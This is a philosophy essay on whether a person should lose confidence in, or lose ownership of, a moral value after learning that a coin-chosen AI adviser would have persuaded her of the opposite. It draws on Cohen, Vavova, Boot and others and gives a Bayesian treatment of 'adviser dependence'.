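# Values that depend on which AI adviser argued with a person

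## The two-adviser case and the two questions it raises

Philosophers who study irrelevant influences ask what a person should believe once she learns that something with no bearing on the truth, such as her upbringing or her choice of university, helped shape her opinions. Philosophers of autonomy ask what makes a person's values her own. A persuasive AI adviser can raise both questions at once. A person might discuss a moral issue with the adviser, be convinced, and then learn that an adviser arguing the other side would have convinced her of the opposite.

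Suppose Mara has never decided whether creating happy new people is good in itself, apart from anything they might do for others. She asks an AI adviser. Before they talk, a coin toss she doesn't know about decides which side the adviser will argue. It lands heads, so the adviser argues that creating happy people is good. It points out that most of us think it would be bad to create a child whose life would contain only suffering, and that we think so because of the suffering. It argues that if suffering in a life counts against creating it, happiness should count in favour. The adviser tells no lies and answers each of Mara's objections, and after an hour she agrees.

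A week later, the company that runs the adviser tells her about the coin. If it had landed tails, the adviser would have argued that nothing can be better unless it is better for somebody, and that nobody is worse off for never having existed. It would have answered her objections just as patiently, and Mara would have been convinced that creating happy people is not good in itself. The company has tested this thoroughly, and she has no reason to doubt it.

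Which view she ends up with can matter a great deal. Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by their total wellbeing, count every additional happy life as a gain. On their view, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the shrinking of families over the last two hundred years has arguably deprived the world of an enormous amount of wellbeing, since the United States alone would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people as such would not count their absence as a loss.

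### Cohen's Oxford and the separated twins

The puzzle is older than AI advisers. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, G. A. Cohen (2000) recalls having to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate work in philosophy in 1961. One of his teachers in Montreal pressed him to go to Harvard, arguing that its leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, far outclassed Oxford's A. J. Ayer. Cohen had no opinion about that. He chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts.

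At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask of any statement whether it was analytic (true because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried") or synthetic (true, if at all, for some more substantial reason, like "all bachelors are tetchy"). In his second year he read Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", which denies that there are any analytic truths. He did not want Quine to be right, but he also did not want to believe something because he wanted to. So he worked hard at Quine's arguments, read several replies and some more sympathetic pieces, and decided that Quine's arguments were not good.

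He was disturbed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and he could not believe that this was an accident. He concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is not a reason to think the distinction is sound.

Cohen thinks students at each university found the local reasons especially impressive because those reasons came with "all the added persuasiveness of personal presentation" and personal relationship. He had read Quine on the page, but he had lived among the people who defended the Oxford view. An AI adviser has a similar advantage, because it gives Mara its reasons in conversation, fits them to what she has just said, and responds to her doubts as they come up. The coin therefore determines both which arguments she hears and which ones reach her with that extra force. Cohen had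 studied the case against his view with some care and still ended up with the view one would expect from his university, so Mara should not assume that reading a summary of the other side would have been enough to free her from the coin's influence.

Cohen's other example is a pair of identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Roman Catholic. They meet after twenty years and argue, but neither changes her mind, because each has heard the other's arguments before and knows how to answer them. Then each realises that if she had grown up in her sister's home, she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this realisation should make it harder for both to go on believing as they did, even though neither has learned anything new about God. He also admits that his own egalitarianism is open to the same doubt. His family were communists,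 and his confidence would be disturbed if he discovered a twin who had grown up in a politically moderate home and was at ease with limited inequality, even if the twin had no new argument.

Two details of the twin case carry over to Mara. First, the twins' discovery threatens only the beliefs they disagree about. It does not threaten their shared Christianity unless they also meet a Jewish triplet, or their belief in God unless they meet an atheist quadruplet. Similarly, the coin gives Mara no reason to doubt anything that both versions of the adviser would have taken for granted, such as that the happiness of people who already exist matters. Second, the twin need not be real. Most of us have no twin, but Cohen thinks it would be crazy to infer that the story has no bearing on us, because a plausible story about a hypothetical twin ought to be just as challenging. Likewise, it is enough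 that Mara herself would have come to hold the opposite view, even if she never meets somebody whom the adviser talked into it.

### What makes an influence irrelevant

An *irrelevant influence* is something that helped cause a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. This definition follows Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), which stresses that irrelevance is always relative to a particular belief and a particular person. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped Elise's opinions about gay rights, but it has no bearing on whether those opinions are true. The same fact is relevant to someone else's belief about where Elise was born. Similarly, Mara's coin is excellent evidence about which side her adviser took but no evidence about the value of creating happy people.

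Unlike the coin, the adviser's arguments do bear on the question, and Mara can give them as her reasons if somebody asks why she holds her view. Cohen likewise allows that people who believe something because of their upbringing can have grounds for it, and he has in mind beliefs that have survived reflection. He claims that upbringing, rather than the quality of their evidence or reasoning, explains why the twins' beliefs differ. In the same way, the coin explains why Mara holds her view rather than its opposite, and it had that effect through the adviser's arguments.

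A belief shaped by an irrelevant influence may still have nothing wrong with it. Vavova separates the question of which influences are irrelevant from the question of which should worry us, and with good reason, since irrelevant factors have influenced nearly everything anyone believes. If every such factor were disqualifying, hardly any belief would survive. Some are clearly harmless. Cohen says that a person whose teachers taught him the earth is round can admit, without being troubled by it, that different teachers might have left him a flat-earther, because his grounds for thinking it round are overwhelming. Cohen denies that the twins can say anything similar, and uses that denial in a formal argument that beliefs like theirs are irrational. Much of philosophers' disagreement about Mara's case would be over whether she is closer to the round-earther or to the twins.

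### Confidence and ownership

Mara might express her unease by saying "Perhaps I am wrong about this" or "Perhaps this isn't really my view." These are different worries, though people easily move from one to the other.

The *justification question* is whether a person should lose confidence in a value on learning how she came to hold it. The *ownership question* is whether the value is authentically her own, correct or not. This second question belongs to the theory of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for governing oneself into competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the values a person acts on are "in some sense one's own". Mara meets the competency conditions, so any problem with her autonomy must concern authenticity.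 The problem may be limited to this one value, since a person can govern herself in general and still fail to do so in one part of her life.

A value can be a person's own and still be ill-founded. Suppose Tomas believes that people generally deserve their misfortunes. He worked this out himself, over many years, from a handful of cases he happened to remember. He has often reconsidered the belief and still approves of it, and he uses it to decide whom to help. His reasoning and his sample are both poor, so he ought to be much less sure than he is, but it would be odd to tell him that the conviction belongs to someone else. Influential accounts of authenticity would also count it as his, because they place no restriction on what a person's values may be.

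The best model for the reverse combination, a value that is well-founded but not one's own, comes from the theory of knowledge. Carter's *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism* (2020) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, joined to a device that produces thoughts. The device makes him think, correctly, that the temperature is 104 degrees, and he accepts the thought without reflecting on it or knowing where it came from. Most epistemologists deny that he *knows* the temperature, although the process is reliable. To test whether he lacks only a supporting reason, Carter upgrades the device so that it also compels him to believe a good one and to base his belief about the temperature on it. Carter argues that Truetemp still does not know the temperature, because the device has bypassed his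 own thinking at every step.

Now put a moral conviction in place of the temperature. A device makes Ines believe that cruelty to animals is wrong, gives her sound arguments for it, and makes her rest the belief on those arguments. She has never stopped to consider whether she accepts any of this. Her conviction has as much support as anyone could ask for, and yet it seems to be the surgeon's work and not hers. (If she did stop, think it over and approve, philosophers would divide over whether it had become hers.)

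Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, quotes a claim Carter later defended in a book, that a belief's autonomy neither entails nor follows from its justification. Mara's case depends on that independence. The rest of Carter's account is harder to apply to her case, because it is about knowledge, and he thinks knowledge and moral responsibility require different sorts of autonomy. A driver who crashes after taking hallucinogenic drugs is responsible if he chose to take them, but not if somebody forced him to. But Carter argues that Truetemp would be no closer to knowing the temperature if he had paid for his own implant. Mara chose to consult an adviser, and whether that choice helps make the resulting value hers may depend on which sort of autonomy one has in mind.

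She faces both questions. Suppose an infallible judge told her that the coin had happened to land on the correct side. She would have no further reason to doubt that creating happy people is good, but she could still wonder whether the view was hers or something an adviser had put there. This second worry hardly arises over ordinary facts. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, a description of a research project, says that deferring to others about facts, such as the safety of vaccines, seems much less problematic than deferring to them about values.

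### Adviser dependence

Real people are less predictable than Mara, so it helps to have a measure that comes in degrees. Let V be the value in question. Call the following difference *adviser dependence*:

adviser dependence = P(she ends up holding V, if the adviser argues for V) − P(she ends up holding V, if the adviser argues against V)

In Mara's case as told, the probabilities are 1 and 0, so the dependence is 1, the highest it can be. If the adviser's side made no difference, it would be 0. Now suppose that, of 100 people who start out exactly where Mara did, 80 would end up holding V after talking to an adviser who argued for it, and 30 would after talking to one who argued against it. The dependence would then be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

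We cannot tell from that figure exactly how many of the 100 are in Mara's position, holding V if the adviser argues for it but not if the adviser argues against it. If the 30 who would accept V even after the adviser argues against it are all among the 80, then 50 people are in her position. But the two groups might overlap by as few as 10 people, in which case 70 would be in her position and another 20 would be contrarians who accept V only when the adviser argues against it. Nor can anyone measure the figure on a single person, who starts out undecided only once. Researchers have to estimate it from experiments that randomly assign many people to one side or the other.

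High dependence alone is not a reason for distrust. A pupil who believes whatever her mathematics teacher argues for has a dependence close to 1 on every theorem in the course, but she can still end up with true beliefs because the teacher argues for true theorems. Mara's trouble arises because her view follows the adviser's side and a coin chose that side. If the side were instead chosen by a process that usually picks the right answer, her dependence would be the same but she would have much less reason for doubt. Her worry about ownership might well remain.

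The same combination matters for proposals that humanity should take a long time to work out its values before making irreversible choices. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted such a "long reflection", which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people reflect on and debate the nature of the good life. People might do this with the help of superintelligent advisers, a possibility Forethought considers in its earlier essay. If they pick advisers with different training and personalities, people who began with very similar values could end up with very different ones for no better reason than Mara's coin.

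## The view that Mara should lose confidence

On Cohen's view, Mara should trust her conviction less because she cannot say that her grounds are better than the ones she would have had if the coin had landed tails. He developed this idea into a formal argument about beliefs that come from upbringing or education, though he was not sure the argument was sound. Later philosophers have tried to refute it or replace it with a more modest one.

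### Cohen's argument

The argument in *Paradoxes of Conviction* compares a person who believes some claim p with someone else who believes a rival claim q. It has three premises:

1. It is not rational to believe p rather than q if you know that you have no good reason to believe p rather than q.
2. You have no good reason to believe p rather than q if you cannot justifiably believe that your grounds for p are better than the other person's grounds for q.
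3. Many people who keep the beliefs of their upbringing realise, or would easily come to realise, that they believe p rather than q because somebody induced them to, and not because their grounds are better than those of people who believe q.

Cohen concludes that the beliefs in the third premise are irrational.

Hardly anyone would reject the first premise. Someone who believed p while admitting that she had no more reason to believe p than q would be admitting that she was irrational. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which Cohen calls "the Principle". He defends it briefly. To believe p, you have to think that your grounds make p more likely than not. But two rival claims cannot both be more likely than not, so if your grounds support p only as well as the other person's support q, they are not good enough. The third premise is about what people know about themselves.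 Cohen thinks that enough Catholics would admit that Presbyterians have grounds no worse than their own, and that they themselves have no independent way of showing that a Presbyterian upbringing is defective.

In Mara's case the rival believer is Tails Mara, which is Mara herself as she would have been if the coin had landed tails. Mara's grounds are the argument from the child whose life would contain only suffering, and the adviser's answers to her objections. Tails Mara's grounds are the argument that nothing can be better unless it is better for somebody, and equally patient answers to her objections. Mara thinks her grounds are better, but Tails Mara would think the same of hers.

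One might reply that Mara's grounds are better, because she has spent an hour on the case for creating happy people and knows the opposing case only from the company's message. Cohen considers a reply of this kind, which he calls the depth solution. People who grow up among believers in p usually hear a more careful and sophisticated case for p than outsiders do, which is why he felt able to dismiss so many attacks on Marxism as superficial. So they may have particularly good grounds for believing p, and the third premise may be overstated.

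Cohen answers that this explains how intelligent and open-minded people can disagree, but does not entitle any of them to carry on as before. A believer in p sees a deeper case for p than for q, but she has no reason to think that a believer in q sees a shallower case for q than she sees for p. Cohen could be fairly sure that Harvard offered as deep a case against the analytic/synthetic distinction as Oxford offered for it. Mara can be even surer, because the company has told her how the other conversation would have gone. Whichever way the coin fell, the case she spent an hour on would look stronger to her than the one she read about in a message.

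The political philosopher Brian Barry thought Cohen's standard of rationality was too high. Suppose two people see the same play and agree about its good and bad features, but disagree about how good it is because different features impress them. Neither seems irrational. Cohen replied that each can comfortably keep his opinion if he thinks he is generally the better judge, but that it is peculiar for them to persist if they attribute the disagreement only to their different backgrounds. Mara cannot claim to be the better judge, because Tails Mara has the same intelligence and moral sensibility. This makes Cohen's challenge harder for her to answer than for the believers in his own examples, who are different people with different teachers.

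Someone might accept Cohen's conclusion and be glad to give up religious and political convictions, which they consider suspect anyway. Cohen suspected that life without them would be bland and lack direction, though he was unsure about this objection. He was more confident that the argument would also threaten beliefs outside religion and politics, since his education had influenced even his abstract belief about analytic truths. So either the argument has a flaw that is hard to find, or people are very irrational where nobody normally thinks they are.

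### Boot's reply

In a 2015 article that borrows Cohen's title, *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Martijn Boot accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the third premise. He argues that people who have thought about their inherited beliefs and kept them think their grounds *are* better. If they didn't, they would change their minds, as Hume did when he gave up the Presbyterianism of his upbringing. Cohen himself studied Quine's arguments and found them unconvincing, so he did not accept the distinction merely because Oxford had taught it to him.

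Boot is right that the premise, as Cohen words it, is about what believers realise, and that many of them would deny it. But the argument still works if the premise says instead that these believers *ought* to realise that they cannot justifiably think their grounds better. Boot acknowledges that whether they ought to realise this is a different question. It is the question that matters for Mara, who certainly thinks her grounds are better.

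Boot also accuses Cohen of confusing causes with reasons. Following the philosopher Gerald Gaus, he distinguishes the *efficient* cause of a belief, which explains why someone first came to hold it, from its *sustaining* cause, which explains why she holds it now. Upbringing is an efficient cause, and the arguments that survive a person's reflection are sustaining causes. Boot thinks that whether it is rational to keep a belief depends on its sustaining causes. If so, the coin is just a fact about Mara's past, and she should judge her view by the arguments that now support it.

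The distinction is a good one, but it does not help Mara much, because the coin selected the arguments she heard rather than giving her a belief for which she later found arguments of her own. If it had landed tails, different arguments would now be sustaining the opposite belief, and she would be just as satisfied with them. Cohen had allowed for this in a note that Boot quotes, which says that upbringing can cause a disagreement indirectly when, because of who their parents were, one person hears certain reasons and another does not.

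Boot's argument is stronger when he asks how much superiority a believer needs to show. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein each thought his own theory of physical reality was better, and neither could prove it conclusively. If they were not irrational, Boot asks, why would Bohr's students be irrational to keep agreeing with him? He adds that a believer's own belief has already survived her reflection, but she cannot be certain that the rival belief would have survived it if she had grown up with that one.

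The example of Bohr and Einstein shows that a person can be rational without a conclusive argument, but not that she can stay just as confident after learning that she would have endorsed whichever side she heard. Boot's point about reflection is more interesting, because it can help people whose adviser dependence is low. If Mara had had a good chance of seeing through the adviser's case for the other side, her acceptance of this side would be some evidence for it. But the company tested this and found that she had no such chance, so the point cannot help her.

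Boot finishes with a story about three philosophers. Harry and Harold learn at Harvard to reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Gerald learns at Oxford to accept it. After thinking it over, Harold and Gerald keep their beliefs, but Harry changes his mind and agrees with Gerald. Cohen's argument counts against Gerald's belief but not Harry's, although they now believe the same thing after the same process of reflection. Boot finds this incoherent, but it seems defensible, because Harry has some evidence that he doesn't simply approve whatever his teachers said when he reflects on it, and Gerald has none.

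Boot eventually grants that upbringing shapes both people's beliefs and the standards by which they judge evidence, so a belief and the reflection that approves of it can support each other. He concludes that it is irrational to hold such a belief without any doubt, given how many equally capable people with other upbringings reject it. He and Cohen still disagree about whether to abandon the belief or hold it less firmly. Mara can be more or less confident, so she needs to know what should lower her confidence, and by how much.

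### Vavova's experiment and her principle

Irrelevant influence alone should not lower Mara's confidence, since hardly any belief is free of it. Vavova uses an imaginary experiment called Primed to show what makes some influences worrying. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. You know nothing about the subject, find the data compelling, and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to tell you that half of the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that all of them did. The experimenters cannot tell you whether you were in that half.

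Perhaps you were in the half that was not primed and read the data correctly. But it would be absurd to reason that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have escaped the priming. The experimenter can use this reasoning to dismiss the worry about herself, because although someone may have primed her, she has no particular reason to believe it. You have learned that there is a 50 per cent chance that someone primed you. Vavova draws the same contrast between a friend who remarks that you might be a brain in a vat and a friend who confesses that yesterday she tossed a coin to decide whether to make you one.

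She proposes the *Good Independent Reason Principle*: to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about p, you must revise your confidence in p accordingly, as far as you can. Being "mistaken" here includes being unreliable, irrational or overconfident as well as having a false belief. A reason is *independent* if it does not rest on p or on the arguments and evidence for p, so you may not use the effectiveness of pet therapy as evidence that you escaped the priming.

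On this view, a fact about a video can bear on what you should think about pets because it can be evidence about the quality of your judgment. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports that some of them count facts about one's upbringing as evidence of this kind. Vavova thinks that ignoring all such evidence would be absurd. If you learned that somebody had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should become less sure of it, even though the hypnosis has no effect on which city is the capital.

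Unlike in Primed, nobody distorted Mara's thinking, and the adviser gave her real arguments. But Vavova does not think that a person must suspect distortion to have reason to lose confidence. She discusses a version of Cohen's story that is just like Primed, in which a cook at one of the two universities drugs the food, causing false beliefs, and Cohen does not know which university it is. She argues that he should also lose confidence in his actual situation, where he regarded the two universities as equally good places to learn philosophy, provided that there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. Oxford and Harvard produce students with opposite beliefs, so there must be error somewhere, and Cohen has no independent reason to think that it is at Harvard.

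The same goes for Mara. If there is a correct answer about whether creating happy people is good, one of the two conversations would have left her with the wrong one, and she has no independent way of telling which. She cannot reason that creating happy people is good, that her adviser argued for this, and that the coin toss therefore gave her the right adviser. The company's message gives her reason to think her conversation was as likely to lead her to the wrong answer as the right one, and she can see this without assuming anything about the value of creating happy people.

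She might reply that she has not acquired a belief, but has come to *care* about there being more happy people. This reply may not protect her. In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter argues that information about where a mental state came from can also make it less rational to keep a desire, a preference or an emotion. His examples include someone who learns that a clever marketing campaign made him prefer a brand of toiletries, and someone who learns that he wants to dance like a chicken because a party entertainer hypnotised him. On Schechter's account, such information makes it harder to explain how the state could be *fitting*, or roughly correct. So far, Mara's only explanation of how her new concern could be fitting is that the coin happened to land the right way.

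It is less clear what Mara should set aside when she assesses herself. Before she met the adviser, she already thought that it would be bad to create a child whose life would contain only suffering. The adviser's argument starts from that thought, so if she keeps it and runs through the argument again, she will soon be as confident as before. But it would be strange if she had to give up that thought, since the coin had nothing to do with it. Christensen (2019), in *Formulating Independence*, says that existing statements of such independence requirements tend to be vague or ambiguous, and that a precise one is hard to find. A sensible rule for Mara might be to keep the thought but set aside her sense of how much it proves, because she formed that sense during the conversation.

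### Why Mara need not prove that she is reliable

A seemingly simpler rule would require Mara to show that she is reliable. Vavova calls a rule of this kind the *No Independent Reason Principle*. It requires you to revise your confidence in p to the extent that you *lack* good independent reason to think that you are *not* mistaken about such matters. A person who has no independent evidence either way may keep her belief under Vavova's own rule but not under this stronger one.

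The stronger rule leads to a very general scepticism. Suppose you believe there is a table in front of you. Under the rule, you need independent reason to think your eyes are not misleading you, so you cannot appeal to what you see. You could touch the table or ask someone whether it is there, but then you need independent reason to trust your touch and hearing. If you might be a brain in a vat, all your senses are in doubt together, and any check would use one of them. So you cannot get the independent reason the rule demands, and you have to lose confidence in the table and everything else you have learned through your senses.

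White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, thinks worries like Cohen's rest on a requirement of this sort, and concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to trust our own reasoning without independent support. Vavova thinks he reaches this conclusion too quickly. Her principle does not lead to scepticism, because the mere possibility of being a brain in a vat is not evidence that you are one. But it still doesn't allow you to argue that you must have escaped the priming.

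Before the message, Mara had no particular reason to distrust her conversation, and Vavova's principle did not require her to do anything. Now she knows that the conversation would have led her to either view, depending on the coin. One could object that this independent evidence gives her only even odds of being wrong, which is not much of a reason to think she is mistaken, so only the stronger rule would require her to revise. But knowing that a process gives the right answer half the time differs from knowing nothing about how reliable it is, which was her position before the message.

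Vavova's principle does not apply in every case where there is plenty of evidence of irrelevant influence. Suppose everything Cohen believed rested on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess himself independently, he would have to set aside the distinction and all his other beliefs with it, which would leave him nothing to go on. Vavova accepts that he would not have to revise his beliefs. Mara's other beliefs do not rest on her view about creating happy people. But many of a person's moral opinions may rest on her most basic values, and if an adviser changed one of those, she would have much less to check the new value against.

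### The guru effect

Sometimes a person can learn that she would have believed the opposite and reasonably remain as confident as before. Vavova imagines that students at Oxford and Harvard might fall under the spell of their teachers, as members of a cult do, and calls this the guru effect. Suppose that Quine, at Harvard, was extremely charismatic and Ayer, at Oxford, was dull. An Oxford student who knew this could reasonably think that charm had misled the Harvard students more than the Oxford students. His reason would be independent because it would assume nothing about analytic truths, so he could count himself lucky to have gone to Oxford.

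Suppose, similarly, that the coin chose between two different advisers for Mara. The one she met writes in numbered paragraphs and never compliments her. The other has a lovely voice, remembers what she is proud of, and convinces nearly everyone of whatever it argues for. If she learns that the charming adviser would have talked her into the opposite view, this need not trouble her, because it would have done so whether or not that view was correct. She can't dismiss the discovery this way in the original case, because the same adviser would have argued either side with the same skill.

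### How far her confidence should fall

Vavova says that how much to revise depends on the details of the case. When a coin chooses the adviser's side, we can include some of these details in a calculation. The calculation is this report's, not Vavova's or Cohen's.

Suppose an adviser discusses many moral questions with many people. Each question has two possible answers, which everyone initially thinks are equally likely, and the adviser tosses a coin to decide which to argue for. It convinces people with probability s₁ when its side is right and s₀ when its side is wrong, and anyone it fails to convince takes the other side. If a person it has convinced sets the arguments aside and goes only by the fact that they convinced her, how confident should she be in her new view?

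The adviser is on the right side half the time. So the probability that it is right and convinces her is s₁/2, and the probability that it is wrong and convinces her is s₀/2. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the probability that it is right, given that it has convinced her, is

confidence = (s₁/2) / (s₁/2 + s₀/2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₀)

Adviser dependence comes from the same two numbers. Let V be the right answer to one of the questions. If the adviser argues for V, she ends up holding V with probability s₁. If it argues against V, she ends up holding V only if it fails to convince her, which has probability 1 − s₀. So

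dependence = s₁ − (1 − s₀) = s₁ + s₀ − 1

If V is the wrong answer, the difference is s₀ − (1 − s₁), which comes to the same thing. Here are three advisers that are equally persuasive when they are right:

| Succeeds when right (s₁) | Succeeds when wrong (s₀) | Confidence after it convinces her | Adviser dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

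The first adviser convinces people just as often when it is wrong, so its success in convincing someone is no evidence that it is right. With the third, people reach the right answer nine times out of ten whichever side it argues, so their conclusions don't depend on its side. Mara's own adviser always succeeds, so s₁ and s₀ are both 1, her dependence is 1, and her confidence should be 0.5, which means she should go back to being undecided.

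The second adviser also shows why Harry might deserve more confidence than Gerald. In 200 conversations, it will argue for the right answer about 100 times, convincing 90 people, and for the wrong answer about 100 times, convincing 60. So 90 of the 150 people it convinces are right (60 per cent), compared with 40 of the 50 who resist it (80 per cent). If Oxford and Harvard worked like this adviser, Harry would be among those who resisted and Gerald among those who were convinced, and it would be reasonable for Harry to be more confident even though they believe the same thing.

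In ethics there is no agreed list of right answers, so nobody can measure s₁ and s₀ directly. Researchers can estimate dependence, however, because they only need to see where people end up. Dependence does not tell us how confident a person should be, but it does set a maximum. Write d for dependence. Since s₁ + s₀ = 1 + d, her confidence should be s₁/(1 + d), and s₁ cannot be more than 1. Therefore

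confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + d)

The ceiling on Mara's confidence is about 0.67 at a dependence of 0.5, about 0.56 at 0.8, and 0.5 at 1. She reaches the ceiling only if the adviser always convinces its listeners when it is right. A low dependence allows her to be confident but does not by itself justify it. For example, if an adviser convinces half of its listeners whether it is right or wrong, the dependence is 0, but her confidence should still be 0.5.

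The ceiling holds only if all of the assumptions above do. If Mara does not start at even odds, the same reasoning limits how far the conversation can move her. Her odds rise by a factor of s₁/s₀, which cannot be more than 1/d. At a dependence of 0.8, if she begins with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the adviser's answer (a confidence of 0.8), she can end up with at most 5 to 1 (about 0.83). If the adviser convinces people as often when it is wrong as when it is right, she should return to 0.8, not 0.5. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, makes the same point about someone who is 0.8 confident that a wall is red, sees what looks like a red wall, and then learns that her colour vision is no better than chance.

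How confident a person should be also depends on how the adviser's side was chosen. Suppose a process that picks the right answer nine times in ten chose it, instead of a coin flip. A person convinced by the first adviser in the table should then be 0.9 confident, even though her dependence would still be 0.8.

The ceiling can also fail if people are allowed to stay undecided. Suppose an adviser convinces half of its listeners when it is right and one in twenty when it is wrong, and leaves the rest undecided. Anyone it convinces should be about 0.91 confident. But dependence is 0.5 for right answers and 0.05 for wrong ones, which averages about 0.28, so the formula would wrongly limit that person's confidence to about 0.78. An experiment that lets people answer "don't know" therefore needs a different calculation.

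Finally, the success rates have to be the same whichever side the coin picks, which rules out cases like the guru effect. Suppose the plain adviser succeeds with probability 0.9 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, while its charming rival succeeds with probability 0.95 either way. The average dependence over many questions is 0.55, which gives a ceiling of about 0.65. But someone who knows that the plain adviser convinced her should be 0.75 confident.

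A critic could grant all of these assumptions and still object that the calculation treats Mara's own judgment like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. Schoenfield explains that many philosophers dislike this because they tend to picture an ideally rational person who has worked out in advance how strongly every possible piece of evidence supports every conclusion. She would not need to consult her own reactions, and learning that they were impaired would not change her view of what the evidence supports. Schoenfield also argues that we cannot consistently treat our judgments about what it is *rational* to believe as instrument readings. To end up at even odds, we would have to say that the evidence by itself favours neither side, and then we could hardly judge that it favours one.

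Her own suggestion is that when ordinary people respond to such doubts, they treat the conclusion they would reach on reflection much as they would treat an expert's opinion. They do not know what that conclusion would be before they have thought about the evidence, and they stop relying on it if they learn that their reflection is unreliable, as they would with an unreliable expert. This seems a fair description of Mara, who did not know what she would make of the arguments until she went through them with the adviser.

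## The view that contingency alone is no reason for doubt

Some philosophers think Mara has less reason to worry than Cohen and Vavova suggest. Almost every opinion has some cause that might not have occurred, and they deny that this alone is a reason for doubt. Most of them accept that certain causes are worrying, so their arguments help Mara only if her coin is not one of those causes.

### The coin in the head and the coin outside it

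Explaining why someone believes something is not by itself a criticism of the belief. Roger White gives the example of his own belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy, which he holds largely because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. That memory both explains and supports his belief. Mara can likewise say that the adviser's arguments both explain and support her view, and that the coin only led her to them.

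What evidence a person has often depends on chance, and this is usually harmless. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, mentions someone who eats at a restaurant because of a chance event and need not doubt her opinion of it for that reason.

If the diner had eaten elsewhere, she would have had no opinion about the restaurant, so nothing suggests that either meal would have misled her. Mara, by contrast, would have reached the opposite opinion on the same question.

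It matters how chance affects a person's moral judgments. If she discovered that a coin toss inside her head fixed each one, she should plainly stop trusting them, because they would respond to nothing except the coin. But if a coin toss determines which teacher she meets, she still listens and thinks for herself, and chance has only decided what she gets to think about.

The coin toss that picked Mara's adviser happened outside her head, but how much comfort this gives her depends on how she judged the adviser's arguments. Imagine a student who accepts good arguments and sees through bad ones. If a coin toss assigns her one of two teachers who disagree, she will end up with the same belief either way, because she would agree with one and reject the other. Mara would have agreed with either adviser, so her belief on this question depended on the toss as much as it would have if the toss had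 happened inside her head.

The real coin left her ability to think about ethics intact, so she can reconsider the question. A coin in her head would also decide the judgments she used to reconsider it, and she could never recover from that. She has reason to distrust this conviction, and perhaps her resistance to very persuasive advisers, but not her moral judgment in general.

A defender of Mara's confidence might object that if the argument Mara heard is in fact good, then she accepted it on its merits, and Tails Mara is just someone whom a bad argument would have fooled. On this view, Mara has no reason to lower her confidence because of someone else's mistake.

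A bet shows the problem with this view. Suppose a judge who knows the right answer sells a ticket that pays £100 if the coin picked the correct side. Before the conversation, Mara would pay at most £50 for it. If the conversation leaves her 0.9 confident that creating happy people is good, and she stays that confident after the company's message, she must also be 0.9 confident that the coin picked correctly, because she knows which side the adviser took. She should now be willing to pay up to £90, but she would have been just as willing if the coin had landed tails.

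Now suppose 100 people do the same, each with a different moral question and a separate toss, and each is offered a ticket for £60. They all think it is a bargain and buy one. Together they spend £6,000, about 50 win, and they get back about £5,000. The people who heard good arguments may have been right to buy, and only the others mistaken, but none of the 100 can use that distinction to decide whether to buy, since each thinks she heard the good arguments.

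### Whether causes matter at all

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a much stronger position. As Vavova presents his view, a person without good reasons for her belief should abandon it, whatever its history. If she has good reasons, they are still good after she learns what led her to them, and she can "count it as a piece of luck" that her upbringing inclined her towards the truth. Dworkin would presumably tell Mara to ignore the coin and look at the arguments again.

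This advice helpfully directs her attention to happy people instead of herself. But Vavova objects that this position would let us ignore even the most damning evidence of our own errors, so long as it was evidence about our evidence. Suppose you believe that the dinosaur Barosaurus was small and lithe, and you discover that the world's experts all think it was big and heavy. Their opinions don't affect the dinosaur's size, but you should obviously change your mind, even if by some fluke you were right. The same goes for finding out that your favourite biology textbook is badly out of date. Vavova reports that Dworkin accepted the consequences of his view.

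The coin in the head is a problem for Dworkin within ethics itself. A person with such a coin could examine one of her moral judgments, find that it fitted well with her others, and conclude that she had been lucky. But the coin would have determined the other judgments too, so their agreement would give her no reason to trust the one she examined.

Others hold views close to Dworkin's. According to Schoenfield, Brian Weatherson and perhaps White hold that even someone who may have swallowed a reason-distorting drug need not lose confidence if her belief was correct to begin with. Applied to Mara, this would mean that she may stay confident if she responded correctly to the arguments, and should never have become confident if she did not. This might be what rationality requires, but she could not use it to decide what to do, because she can find out whether she responded correctly only by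 using the judgment she has been given reason to doubt.

*The Epistemology of Enculturation* (Joshua White, 2016) describes a milder way of dismissing the worry, proposed by Adam Elga. Some sets of beliefs are coherent and stable but unjustified, and nobody has an independent reason to think that her own beliefs are not like that. Elga thinks that learning about the accidents that shaped a belief reminds us of this general sceptical problem but does not make it worse. Roger White does not go so far. He agrees that whatever we believe, we might have believed otherwise and thought ourselves right, but he resists concluding that we should worry no more about such cases than about whether there is an external world.

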